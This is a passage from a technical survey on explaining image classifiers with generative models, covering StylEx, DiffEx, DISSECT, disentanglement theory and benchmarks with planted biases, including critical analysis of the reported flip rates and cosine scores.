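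A preference for small changes can also hide the cue a classifier mainly uses. In another experiment by Bender and colleagues, a classifier had to judge the brightness of a square but learned to use the brightness of the background. DiME flipped 31.9% of the predictions, but none of those edits worked mainly through the background. Changing a whole background alters many pixels, so a search that penalises distance from the original image will tend to avoid it. Goldwasser and Hooker similarly point out that penalising the number of changed pixels rules out simple changes in lighting. Distance may not be the whole explanation. Without its smoothing step, Bender and colleagues' own method flipped the predictions for only 2% of these images, so the classifier's gradients were probably also hard to follow.

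### Unlabelled images do not determine the axes

In the invented example, lighting, pose and the mark each had its own axis. A real generator may not separate attributes this way, and unlabelled images aren't enough to determine which axes are the right ones.

Suppose a generator has one latent number a for eyeglasses and another, b, for grey hair, and draws both independently from a standard normal distribution. Now define

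u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The coordinates u and v are also independent and normally distributed. A second generator could take u and v, convert them back to a and b, and produce the same images equally often, but raising u would add both eyeglasses and grey hair. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this. For any latent distribution with two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to mix all the coordinates without changing the distribution.

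The classifier doesn't determine which set of axes to use either. If the "old" logit is 3a + 4b in the first generator's coordinates, it is 4.95u − 0.71v in the second's. Scoring the first generator's axes shows two attributes of similar importance, while scoring the second's shows one dominant axis, which the auditor might call "age". Guided search returns the same edit from both generators, a mixture of eyeglasses and grey hair, because this change of coordinates is only a rotation and reflection and preserves lengths.

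Locatello and colleagues add that the theorem covers arbitrary generators, and that real ones may have structure a method can exploit. But when they trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which learn an encoder and a generator together, the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they found no reliable way to pick out the models with good separation.

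*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which PCA and ICA recover the true attributes. PCA does so if the attributes are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. ICA allows directions that aren't perpendicular, but the attributes must be independent and at most one may be normally distributed.

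Leemann and colleagues also propose criteria for correlated attributes, based on how each one affects the pixels. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer develop this idea into a direct reply to the impossibility theorem in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026). They define attributes as factors whose effects on the image are perpendicular everywhere, so M is diagonal at every latent code. They prove that, under some further technical conditions, the images determine these factors except for their order and scale. The factors may be correlated, but every combination of their values must be possible.

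This advances the theory, but perpendicular factors need not be the attributes a person would name. Ageing a face changes many of the same pixels as greying its hair, so "age" and "grey hair" can't both be factors in this sense. An auditor who wants named attributes will usually need outside information. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analyse what weaker forms of labelling, such as matched pairs of images, can guarantee. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) likewise describes auxiliary information as a central way to make the factors identifiable.

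### Attributes that occur together in the training photographs

The condition that every combination must be possible is strict. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives another set of conditions, but it also assumes that each factor can vary freely. Photographs of people often don't satisfy this assumption, as in the earlier example of a collection without long-haired men.

Correlations between factors can entangle a generator's latent coordinates even when every combination of factors occurs in the training data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved that if the true factors are correlated and the latent coordinates are independent, a generator that matches the training data exactly must be entangled. If each factor had its own axis, the generator would produce rare combinations too often. They trained 180 models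 on scenes in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, and even the model that separated the two best had two coordinates that each changed both size and angle. A few labels were enough to correct such models after training.

The proof applies to StyleGAN's Z space, whose coordinates are independent, but not directly to W, which can take on the correlations of the data. In practice, edits in W don't always separate correlated attributes. In InterFaceGAN, for example, age and eyeglasses still changed together in W.

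*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, gives the example of hats and glasses, which people often wear together outdoors. In a GAN trained on such photographs, the direction that adds glasses also adds a hat. If an auditor uses this direction to test a hat classifier, the score rises, and the auditor may conclude that the classifier relies on glasses when it has only detected the hat. Guided search has the same problem because it uses the same generator.

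Ramaswamy and colleagues correct the edit with labels for both attributes. Let w_g and w_t be the unit vectors for glasses and hats, c = w_gᵀw_t their cosine, and s the glasses score of the code z. The corrected code is

z′ = z − [2s/(1 − c²)] (w_g − c w_t).

This reverses the glasses score and leaves the hat score unchanged, at least as measured by the linear classifiers in latent space. The code has to move a distance of 2|s|/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 times as far at a cosine of 0.9 as at a cosine of zero. The more strongly the two directions overlap, the more likely the corrected image is to look unrealistic. The auditor also has to know about the hats already, so the correction doesn't help when searching for unknown attributes.

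A direction found using labels for only the wanted attribute may also change other attributes. In the older face generator that Shen and Zhou tested, InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24 and the gender score by 0.37. An auditor who relied on the direction's name would have been testing gender more than eyeglasses.

In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues use this weakness to find correlated attributes. When most smiling faces in the data are women's, a direction fitted to smiling labels also changes perceived gender. The size of that change depends on regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted weights small. The researchers therefore fit two directions with different penalties and combine them so that smiling cancels out. If one direction changes smiling by 1 and gender by 0.5,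 and the other changes them by 1 and 0.2, subtracting the second from the first gives a direction that changes only gender, by 0.3. They prove that a suitable combination exists in a simplified model with normally distributed features, and search for it by trying different weightings of the two directions.

The method needs labels only for smiling, plus a person or another model to check that the smile stays fixed. The direction it finds shows what is correlated with smiling in the data, but a particular classifier may not use that attribute, so the auditor still has to measure how the classifier's logit changes along that direction.

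### How each failure shows

The auditor can see some of these failures in the traversal or the scores, but can find others only by comparing several directions or looking at the training data.

| Search | Failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring existing directions | The list leaves out an attribute because it changes the image too little | The listed directions together flip few predictions, and lower-ranked directions score higher |
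| Scoring existing directions | The step is too short for a small attribute | The score keeps rising with longer steps while the images stay realistic |
| Scoring existing directions | The axes mix attributes | Another method, or another generator trained on the same data, divides the same changes differently |
| Guided search | A conspicuous change accompanies the one the classifier uses | A direction for the conspicuous change alone barely moves the logit |
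| Guided search | The edit is adversarial | The logit changes a lot but the image hardly does, or a separately trained copy doesn't respond |
| Guided search | A distance penalty excludes large changes, such as a new background | The result changes when the auditor weakens the penalty |
| Guided search | The search returns the target attribute (the trivial solution) | The traversal changes the very thing the classifier should predict |
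| Both | The generator ties two attributes together | They change together along many directions and also occur together in the training photographs |
| Both | The generator can't draw the attribute | Reconstructing a photograph changes its score before any edit |

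## Training the generator with the classifier in the loop

Neither scoring existing directions nor optimising a new one will find an attribute that the classifier uses if the generator can't draw it. StylEx tries to prevent this by training the generator together with the audited classifier, so that the latent space has to represent the features that affect the classifier's output. AttFind then searches that space. *Explaining in Style* also reports results for a generator trained without the classifier, which helps show when the extra training is worthwhile.

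### How StylEx trains its generator

An ordinary StyleGAN2 draws images from random numbers. StylEx takes a training image x and learns to redraw it:

1. An encoder E turns x into a latent code, w = E(x).
2. The audited classifier computes its output C(x), and StylEx appends this to w.
3. The generator computes its style values from the combined list and draws a reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
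4. The discriminator scores how real x′ looks, and the classifier computes C(x′).
5. An optimiser adjusts the encoder, generator and discriminator, while the classifier stays fixed.

The total loss is

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

L_adv rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real, and L_reg is the StyleGAN2 penalty that makes a generator easier to invert. The reconstruction loss L_rec is a weighted sum of the pixel differences between x′ and x, their LPIPS distance, and the difference between their latent codes. For the original model, van de Geijn and colleagues list a weight of 1 for the pixel term and 0.1 for each of the other two.

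The last term compares the classifier's probabilities for the reconstruction with those for the original:

L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)] = Σ_k C_k(x′) log[C_k(x′)/C_k(x)],

where C_k is the probability of class k. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

The classifier loss, L_cls, matters because a reconstruction can leave out a detail that barely affects the pixel error but changes the classifier's output. Suppose a retinal photograph has small deposits covering 0.5% of its area, and the classifier gives it a 90% probability of disease. If the reconstruction leaves out the deposits, changing those pixels by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average pixel error rises by only 0.002. But if the probability of disease falls to 10%, L_cls rises from 0 to 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76.

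The StylEx team appended C(x) to the latent code because they expected this to give StyleSpace more coordinates that affect the classifier's decision. Each style value is a weighted sum of the numbers in w and C(x), so part of it can rise or fall directly with the classifier's output.

Medical versions modify this training. Atad and colleagues also gave the predicted label to the discriminator, which can then reject a healthy-looking X-ray labeled "diseased". Lang and colleagues required the reconstruction to match the original's activations inside the classifier as well as its output. For most tasks, they also trained the classifier to predict sex and age alongside the medical condition, conditioned the generator on all these outputs, and included them in the loss. After ranking attributes by their effect on the medical prediction, they measured how each one changed the sex and age predictions,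 which is how they connected the eyeliner attribute to sex.

### Flip rates with and without the classifier

The StylEx team took 1,000 random images per classifier, changed up to ten attributes in each, and counted how often the prediction flipped. They compared three setups, two of which used AttFind, one with the classifier in the generator's training and one without. The third, a baseline adapted from Wu and colleagues, uses an ordinary StyleGAN2 and selects the style coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes, relative to their spread. It doesn't measure how the classifier responds to an edit. The table gives the flip rates in per cent.

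| Classifier | AttFind, trained with classifier | AttFind, trained without classifier | Label difference, ordinary generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wild cat species | 66.7 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Perceived age | 93.9 | 93.0 | 16.9 |
| Perceived gender | 83.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |

This is the clearest evidence so far on when coordinates learned without the classifier are enough. For faces, training with the classifier added 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 images, each rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so these gains could easily be due to chance.

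For the face classifiers, the choice of search mattered far more than training with the classifier. Replacing label differences with AttFind raised the flip rate by 68 points for gender and 76 for age. A label difference is only a correlation, so a coordinate chosen this way may not affect the classifier. For wild cats, training with the classifier mattered more, raising the flip rate by 48 points, compared with 7 from switching to AttFind.

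*Explaining in Style* attributes the large gains for leaves and retinas to subtle, local features that an ordinary GAN is likely to miss. This explains the gain for wild cats less well, since lions and cheetahs differ all over. Perhaps appending C(x) gathered many of the differences between the species into fewer coordinates, so ten edits were more often enough. The experiment can't test this because it removed C(x) and the classifier loss together.

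The face results also support a narrower conclusion than the small gains suggest. Similar flip rates don't show that the two generators produced the same attributes. Perceived age and gender affect large parts of a face, so any good face generator has to represent them. A face classifier that relied on a small detail, such as an earring, might behave more like the retinal one.

### Why the ordinary retinal generator failed

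The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. One known sign is small deposits called hard exudates. When the StylEx team trained the generator without the classifier, its retinal images collapsed into the "healthy" class. The flip rate was therefore probably 0% because the generator had no coordinate that could change the classification, not because AttFind overlooked one.

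A healthy retina can look just as real as a diseased one, so a generator can do well on the adversarial loss without drawing any lesions, an extreme case of mode dropping. The classifier loss penalises this omission because the classifier should label the reconstruction of every diseased training image as diseased too. In the *Explaining in Style* supplement, the top four attributes after this training are exudates, cotton-wool spots (pale patches on the retina), haemorrhages and clustered exudates.

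An auditor who scored the ordinary generator's coordinates would have found that none of them affected the classifier, and might have concluded that the classifier used no visible feature. Running the classifier on reconstructions of diseased retinas before the search would have revealed the problem.

### What people recognised in the edits

The StylEx paper also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and had to pick which of two others showed the same change, so guessing would give 50%. For StylEx's top six attributes, they were correct 96% of the time for gender (against 78% for the label-difference baseline), 98% for age (against 85%), 92% for leaves (against 91%) and 93% for cats and dogs (against 65%).

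The two methods were almost equal for leaves, although the baseline's edits flipped only 14.6% of predictions. People can easily recognise an attribute that hardly affects the classifier. The study also didn't test AttFind on an ordinary generator, so StylEx's lead may come from the search, the generator or both.

In a second study, participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's attributes, every description shared a word, which was true of fewer than half of the baseline's attributes. The result for "glasses" is weaker than the shared word suggests. In the supplement's examples, only six people described that attribute, and they disagreed about the change. One wrote that the glasses got larger and another that they became smaller, while the supplement labels the attribute "Add/Remove Glasses". The paper also calls this the top attribute for perceived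 age, but the supplement lists it third, after skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness.

### What the replications could check

Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated both user studies, with 30 participants in each, and found similar accuracy of 94% for gender and 98% for age. Some of their material came from the original supplement, so their results mainly confirm that people can recognise the attributes StylEx had already found.

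Van de Geijn and colleagues could not test whether training with the classifier improves the generator. The StylEx team had released only one trained model and couldn't share the training code because it depended on internal software. Van de Geijn and colleagues therefore wrote their own code and tried it on handwritten 8s and 9s at 32 × 32 pixels. The reconstruction error often stalled, and some runs didn't recover within 50,000 steps. The successful run they show used a classifier that always predicted 8, so the generator was in effect trained without a classifier.

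Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) got further in a separate replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*. They wrote their own training code, trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution, and ran a user study with 54 people. Participants could identify the attributes "to a certain degree", and the edits were enough to flip predictions. But the images were much poorer than those in the original paper, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

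Van der Vleuten and colleagues also found that the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, rose as they changed more attributes. The flip rates above allow up to ten changes per image, so some of those flips may come from images that no longer look like the training photographs.

### Rewarding influence on the classifier directly

StylEx wasn't the first method to build the classifier into the generator's training. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, split the latent code into two groups of numbers. The causal factors c should affect the classifier's output Y, while the remaining factors r account for everything else in the images. Training maximises

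I(c; Y) + λD.

D measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of the training images. I(c; Y) is the mutual information between c and Y, defined as the average of log[p(c, Y)/(p(c)p(Y))]. It is zero if knowing c doesn't help predict Y.

Mutual information normally measures association, not causation. The two agree here because the method draws c and r independently. Setting c by intervention gives

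p(Y | do(c)) = ∫ p(Y | c, r) p(r) dr,

and since r has the same distribution whatever the value of c, the right-hand side is just p(Y | c). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that this causal reading depends on their modelling assumptions. If training leaves the factors dependent on each other, it no longer holds.

The weight λ controls a trade-off. In a two-dimensional example, the classifier gave a high score only when both features were present. With a small λ, both causal factors pointed in nearly the same direction, which raised both features together. A larger λ made the factors closer to perpendicular, because two nearly identical factors can't reproduce the variety of the data. To choose the settings, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first train with no causal factors and add ordinary ones until the images stop improving. They then convert these into causal factors one at a time, raising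 λ as needed, until the mutual information levels off.

For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, the generator ended up with one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor turned one digit into the other, while changing the others altered features such as slant and thickness without affecting the prediction. In a second test, on pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomizing a causal factor greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomizing the other factors had a negligible effect.

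The method separates what the classifier uses from what it ignores, but it may not separate two attributes that the classifier uses. If eyeglasses and grey hair both affect perceived age, each of the two causal axes could mix them, because rotating the axes this way leaves I(c; Y) and D unchanged. Unsupervised directions have the same ambiguity, but here it is limited to the causal factors.

Mutual information can also miss effects that cancel out. Suppose adding eyeglasses flips the classifier's answer for every face, from young to old for half of them and from old to young for the rest. Adding eyeglasses leaves the proportion of "old" answers at half, so the mutual information between eyeglasses and the answer is zero. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a variant, I(c; Y | r), that holds the other factors fixed and would detect this effect.

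*Explaining in Style* calls O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method the closest earlier one in spirit, but notes that it works only on small images and doesn't demonstrate explanations with several attributes. Their training objective rewards factors for affecting the classifier, while StylEx requires only that each reconstruction get the same prediction as its original, then uses AttFind to search for influential coordinates.

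### DiffEx and diffusion autoencoders

In DiffEx, Bourou and colleagues apply StylEx's approach to a diffusion autoencoder. They append the classifier's score to the encoder's output and use the result as the semantic code. They train the model to minimise the usual diffusion loss, which is the error in predicting the noise added to an image, plus a weighted version of StylEx's KL term.

DiffEx then learns directions with a contrastive loss, as LatentCLR does, and adds a penalty for directions whose outputs are correlated. LatentCLR compares how edits change the generator's internal features, whereas DiffEx compares how they change the output of a small extra network that takes only latent codes. This avoids running the slow diffusion model, but two directions can then produce the same visible change even if the network's outputs for them differ. That might be another reason all the directions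 for the Golgi images showed the same scattering.

The last stage ranks the directions by their effect on the classifier and removes images that are already explained, much as AttFind does. For a gender classifier, the top direction shortened the hair, and another added make-up. For breast cancer cells treated with a toxic drug, one of the top three directions removed the cytoplasm and left a single nucleus, another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept several nuclei, and the third drew the nuclei together and dimmed the red channel.

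Bourou and colleagues compared DiffEx with an older method, Global Counterfactual Directions, which searches a diffusion autoencoder trained without the classifier. On faces, the older method moved the gender classifier's score further but changed several attributes at once, while DiffEx mainly shortened the hair. The DiffEx images were more similar to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.67 compared with 0.55, where 1 means identical. The two methods' images were almost equally distant from real images, at 0.12 and 0.13. On the two sets of microscopy images, the older method found no usable explanation.

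This is weak evidence that DiffEx separates attributes better. It comes from one face classifier, a few example pictures and the visual judgement of DiffEx's developers, with no flip rates or independent ratings. They also didn't match the edits by their effect on the classifier's score, and a weaker edit usually changes the image less. It would be fairer to shorten the older method's steps until both methods moved the score equally, then count the attributes that each changed.

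The failure on cells is more striking, but its cause is unclear. Bourou and colleagues suspect that a direction computed from one image doesn't work on others when the images vary so much. Given the retina results, the autoencoder may instead have missed the relevant details because it was trained without the classifier. Running both searches on the same autoencoder would distinguish between these explanations.

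### Can the generator exaggerate a cue?

A generator trained to satisfy a classifier may draw cues more strongly than they appear in real photographs. StylEx's loss doesn't reward this directly, since it penalises a reconstruction whether its score is too high or too low. But matching the total score doesn't guarantee that each cue has the right strength.

Suppose a faint texture contributes 2 to a diseased retina's logit and exudates contribute 1, but the generator can't draw the texture. It could match the logit of 3 by drawing the exudates three times as strongly, if the classifier responds in proportion. AttFind would then overstate the role of exudates and miss the texture. The pixel loss penalizes this substitution, but only weakly when the exudates are small.

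The generator could also learn faint adversarial patterns, because the gradient of L_cls reaches it through the classifier. Bourou and colleagues found that their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate on reconstructed images and took this as a sign that there were no adversarial artefacts. This isn't strong evidence, because they had trained the autoencoder to reproduce those classifiers' scores, and adversarial patterns are one way it could do so. The accuracy of a separately trained classifier on the same images would be stronger evidence.

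*TACE* (2024), which proposes an alternative for medical images, argues that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ and so produces anatomy that matches no real condition. But a change of shape isn't always an error. When Lang and colleagues audited a classifier of abnormal chest X-rays, one of the top attributes was an enlarged left ventricle, a recognised sign of heart disease. The loss applies only to reconstructions, not to later edits, so nothing in training keeps a large edit anatomically plausible.

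Even an exaggerated edit accurately measures how the classifier responds to the edited image, but real images may not vary in that way or by that much. Lang and Mosseri make the related point that StylEx "explains a classifier, not reality". Another attribute in the chest X-ray audit was darkness, and the classifier was more likely to label darker images abnormal. Lang and colleagues' panel suggested that this came from portable machines, whose exposure varies more and which hospitals often use for sicker patients. An auditor could check this without a generator by comparing the classifier's errors on portable and standard X-rays.

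### The cost of retraining

The StylEx team told van de Geijn and colleagues that training took about a week on eight graphics cards. Because the classifier is part of the loss, each new classifier requires a new generator, even if the photographs stay the same. At that rate, auditing ten face classifiers would take about 560 card-days, while a single generator trained without a classifier could serve all ten. Training several outputs together, as Lang and colleagues did with sex and age, saves some of this time if the outputs belong to one classifier. The auditor also needs the classifier's gradients to train the generator.

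Retraining the generator for each classifier also makes classifiers harder to compare. If the search finds different attributes for two age classifiers, the classifiers may rely on different attributes, or one generator may have learned eyeglasses better than the other. Scoring both classifiers with both generators would help distinguish these explanations.

StyleGAN limits where the method can be used. Lang and colleagues report that StyleGAN works well on standardised images such as X-rays, but can struggle when backgrounds and camera angles vary, as in photographs of skin conditions.

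It therefore makes sense to try an ordinary generator first and retrain with the classifier only if it fails. The retinal generator would fail at reconstruction, because it would reconstruct diseased images as healthy. The wild-cat generator might reconstruct its images well enough, but ten edits would then flip only 19% of the predictions. In either case, training with the classifier is worth trying. For the two face classifiers, it would have taken another week of computation and raised the share of flipped predictions by less than one percentage point.

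## Comparisons on classifiers with a known bias

Nobody knew for certain which attributes the StylEx classifiers had learned to use, so the flip rates couldn't show whether a search had found the right ones. Researchers can test this by planting a known bias in a classifier. For example, they might train a shape classifier on images in which most hearts are large and most other shapes are small, so that it learns to use size as a cue, and then check whether a search finds size.

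Few published tests of this kind include both existing directions and guided search. The largest is by Li and Xu, who compared their own guided search with two sets of unsupervised directions.

### Li and Xu's set-up

Li and Xu used two collections of simple images. SmallNORB contains photographs of toys, such as cars, planes and animals, labelled with four attributes, including category, lighting and viewing angle. dSprites contains drawings of hearts, squares and ellipses, labelled with five attributes: shape, size, orientation and two position coordinates.

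Each test used one attribute as the target and another as the bias. The classifier was trained on skewed data, in which 90% of the images in one class had one value of the bias attribute and 90% of those in the other class had the opposite value. The generators were five kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), trained on balanced data, with latent codes of only ten numbers.

The paper reports 480 settings. But with five generators, the 12 ordered pairs of four attributes make 60 settings and the 20 ordered pairs of five attributes make 100, for a total of 160. The published percentages fit these smaller numbers, so 480 may count each setting once for each of the three methods.

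The first set of unsupervised directions was the ten coordinate axes of each VAE. The second came from the Hessian Penalty, a method for finding directions whose effects don't depend on each other. To choose one direction from a set, Li and Xu dropped the direction closest to the target attribute, generated traversals along the others and kept the direction that produced the largest total variation in the classifier's output. Their own method optimised a hyperplane for large total variation, with a penalty for overlap with the target attribute.

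### The metric and the results

To obtain the right answers, Li and Xu encoded all the images and used the labels to fit one direction per attribute, forcing these directions to be perpendicular. If b̂ is the direction a method returns, b the true direction of the bias and t that of the target attribute, the score is

Δcos = |cos(b̂, b)| − |cos(b̂, t)|.

A method that returns the bias exactly scores 1, and one that returns the target attribute scores −1. A random direction scores 0 on average, and a direction that mixes the bias and the target equally also scores 0, so we can't use the score to tell a method that partly found the bias from one that found nothing.

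The table gives averages over all settings. The "settings led" column shows how often each method had the highest Δcos.

| Images | Direction | Cosine with bias | Cosine with target | Δcos | Settings led | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | VAE axes | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 17% | 0.15 |
| SmallNORB | Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 32% | 0.14 |
| SmallNORB | Guided search | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 52% | 0.13 |
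| SmallNORB | True bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.06 |
| dSprites | VAE axes | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 22% | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Hessian Penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 41% | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Guided search | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 37% | 0.07 |
| dSprites | True bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.03 |

Guided search had the highest average score on both collections, although the Hessian Penalty led in more of the dSprites settings. The scores also varied a lot between settings. On SmallNORB, the standard deviation for guided search was 0.21, almost twice its average score.

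### Did any method find the bias?

None of the three methods found a direction whose cosine with the true bias exceeded 0.24. Two random directions in a ten-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.26, so by this measure a random direction would have come as close to the bias as any of the methods did.

Guided search scored higher because its penalty kept it away from the target attribute. When Li and Xu removed the penalty, Δcos fell to −0.02 on SmallNORB and −0.01 on dSprites, about the same as for the Hessian Penalty. So the advantage came from the labels for the target attribute, not from optimising against the classifier.

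An auditor could use the same labels to improve the unsupervised directions, by subtracting the component along t from each one. For the Hessian Penalty on SmallNORB, this would reduce the cosine with the target from 0.26 to 0 and raise the cosine with the bias slightly, to 0.24/√(1 − 0.26²), or about 0.25. Δcos would then be 0.25 instead of −0.02, well above the 0.12 for guided search. This is a rough estimate, because it uses averages and assumes that the auditor knows t exactly. But dropping only the direction closest to the target is a much weaker correction than the guided search received.

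The guided search had another apparent advantage, which turned out not to matter. Its penalty covered every attribute except the bias, so on SmallNORB it was given three of the four attributes to avoid. With labels for the target attribute only, it scored 0.14.

A stronger bias also barely improved the guided search. When Li and Xu raised the skew of the classifier's training data from 75% to 99%, the cosine between the guided direction and the bias rose only from 0.23 to 0.25. A search that was finding the bias should improve more than that when the classifier relies on the bias more heavily.

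However, the cosine may be a poor measure of what an edit does. In one SmallNORB example, where the planted bias was the toy's category, the guided traversal correctly turned a car into a plane, while the Hessian Penalty's traversal mainly changed the lighting. Yet their cosines with the true bias were 0.13 and 0.14. In a dSprites example, the guided traversal correctly turned a heart into an ellipse, but its cosine was only 0.05. Different latent vectors can evidently produce the same visible change, so measuring which attributes changed in the images would have been better.

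### Why the true bias scored lower than the directions found

The last column of the table shows that total variation was lower along the true bias than along the directions that the methods returned, which is a problem for both kinds of search. On SmallNORB, it was 0.06 along the true bias and 0.13 to 0.15 along the returned directions. On dSprites, it was 0.03, compared with 0.07 to 0.09. An auditor who ranked the true direction with the others by total variation would have placed it last.

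Li and Xu's explanation is that the directions found weren't quite perpendicular to the target attribute. The traversals therefore changed both the bias and the target, and the two effects added up.

This can't be the whole explanation. Each traversal had 20 images, and therefore 19 gaps between neighbours. Assuming the classifier's output stays between 0 and 1, a steady rise can average at most 1/19, or about 0.05, per gap. An average of 0.13 means that the output moved by about 2.5 in total, so it must have reversed direction at least twice. The searches were therefore returning directions along which the output went up and down, which is the weakness of total variation described earlier. A toy that turns as the code moves could produce this pattern, since the classifier may respond differently to each view.

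Both the guided search and the selection of unsupervised directions used total variation as the score, so the comparison shows little about how well either approach could do with a better one. One such score would be the difference between the classifier's outputs at the two ends of the traversal, which wouldn't increase just because the output goes up and down in between.

### A generator trained on skewed data

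The balanced generators made the task easier than a real audit, in which the auditor often trains the generator on the same photographs as the classifier, with the same correlations. Li and Xu repeated the SmallNORB test with generators trained on the 90% skew. Guided search scored 0.11, slightly less than before, while the VAE axes fell from 0.05 to −0.01 and the Hessian Penalty from −0.02 to −0.04. Guided search now led in 60% of the settings.

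The result for the axes fits Träuble and colleagues' proof that correlated data entangle independent coordinates. The penalty counteracts part of this mixing, but the guided direction's cosine with the bias was still only 0.24. The total variation along the true bias also fell to 0.02, compared with 0.09 or 0.10 along the directions the three methods returned, so the true bias would have been even harder to find by ranking directions by total variation.

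### The tests on faces

Li and Xu also tested all four combinations of two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FFHQ, with two StyleGAN generators. They hadn't planted a bias in these classifiers, so they had no known answer and treated whichever of the existing directions for age, smile, eyeglasses and pose had the largest total variation as the true bias.

This is circular because guided search maximises the same quantity. If total variation picks the wrong attribute, the search still scores well for picking the same one. Results on the simpler image collections suggest this could easily happen.

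Guided search reached an absolute cosine of 0.28 for the FFHQ classifier with the CelebA-HQ generator, far above the chance level of 0.035 in W space. In the other three combinations it reached 0.05 to 0.07, which random directions exceed fairly often. The Hessian Penalty's cosines ranged from 0.0007 to 0.06. Guided search did find directions nearly orthogonal to the target attribute, with cosines of 0.004 or less.

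The reference directions were also weak. Along the gender direction, the total variation was only 0.04 or 0.05 in three of the four combinations. A steady rise from 0 to 1 over the six images in a traversal would give 0.2, so moving along this direction changed the gender classifier's output by roughly a quarter of its range.

Ten participants who looked at traversals from both methods, for classifiers of objects and scenes, did find the guided directions easier to name. With towers, they answered "cannot tell" 52% of the time for the Hessian Penalty's direction and 12% for the guided one. Most described the guided direction as a change into or out of the Eiffel Tower. With bedrooms, the figures were 44% and 24%. These classifiers had no planted bias either, so the study measures how easy the edits were to describe, not whether they were right.

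Li and Xu did not include GANSpace or SeFa among their baselines, although both methods work on the StyleGAN generators they used. No published study appears to have tested either method on a classifier with a planted bias, so auditors of face classifiers lack the comparison they would most want, between a few hundred principal components scored by the classifier and one optimised direction.

### Classifiers with two planted cues

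A classifier may also have learned more than one shortcut. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) planted several cues at once and checked whether a method could find them separately.

DISSECT trains the generator with the classifier in the loop, as StylEx does. The auditor chooses the number of concepts, K. The generator receives an image, a concept's index and a target classifier output, and is trained to redraw the image to match. A second network, like Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor, predicts which concept changed, so training makes the concepts more distinct.

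For comparison, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained the same kind of generator without the second network, a baseline they call EPE-mod. They also trained five VAEs designed to separate attributes, adding a loss term that favours latent coordinates that affect the classifier. The VAEs are therefore not purely unsupervised, but they come closest among the methods tested.

There were three tests:

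- **Coloured shapes.** The classifier answered "yes" if the object was red or the floor was cyan, so there were two cues to find.
- **Drawn skin lesions.** Asymmetry, jagged borders, mixed colours and large size determined the label "melanoma". Surgical markings were a planted shortcut, because they appeared more often on the melanoma images.
- **Smiling faces.** In the training photographs, everyone who smiled had blond hair or a fringe, and everyone else had dark hair and no fringe.

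The table shows how often the classifier put an edited image in the requested class and what share of edits a separate network could trace to the right concept.

| Test | Method | Requested class reached | Edits traced to the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Five VAEs | 50–52% | 1–100% |
| Coloured shapes | EPE-mod | 99.7% | 30.3% |
| Coloured shapes | DISSECT | 98.7% | 100% |
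| Skin lesions | EPE-mod | 95.3% | 0.7% |
| Skin lesions | DISSECT | 97.8% | 74.6% |
| Smiling faces | EPE-mod | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Smiling faces | DISSECT | 99.2% | 96.1% |

EPE-mod controlled the classifier almost perfectly but used the same change for each of its concepts. On the coloured shapes, it found one of the two cues twice, while DISSECT found both. In the examples from the other tests, DISSECT also separated blond hair from a fringe and produced surgical markings as a separate concept. On the faces, both methods reached the requested class at nearly the same rate, so comparing flip rates alone would not have revealed the difference.

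The VAEs had the opposite weakness. Four of the five produced concepts that were easy to tell apart, but changing those concepts hardly affected the classifier. This isn't a fair test of scoring existing directions, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues fixed in advance which latent coordinates should matter instead of testing all of them and keeping the best. The VAE images were also so poor that another network could almost always distinguish them from real ones, which may be why the classifier didn't respond as intended.

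DISSECT's success also depended on some choices that an auditor couldn't make as easily. For the shapes and faces, the team set K to 2, the number of cues they had planted. The developers also judged which cues the method had found by interpreting example images themselves, and they didn't study how other people would describe those images. Still, the tests indicate that asking a guided search for several directions isn't enough to get several attributes unless something in the training makes the directions differ.

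### Diffusion autoencoders with a 98% shortcut

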